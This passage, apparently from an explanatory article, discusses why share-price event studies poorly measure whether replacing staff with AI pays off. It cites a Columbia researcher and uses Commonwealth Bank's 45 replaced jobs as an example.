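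Even a good event study would measure only what investors expected. They might sell because the layoff reveals weak demand, even if the AI does the work well. They might also expect rivals to adopt the same AI and competition to force companies to pass the savings on to customers. Daniel Keum, a management researcher at Columbia Business School, similarly argues that the gain cancels out if every company uses AI to cut costs.

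Many replacements are also too small to affect a share price. If each of the 45 jobs at Commonwealth Bank cost A$100,000 a year, the saving would have been A$4.5 million a year for a bank worth about A$259 billion. To find out whether a replacement of that size paid off, the bank would have to compare the department's wages, overtime, AI fees and repeat calls before and after the change.
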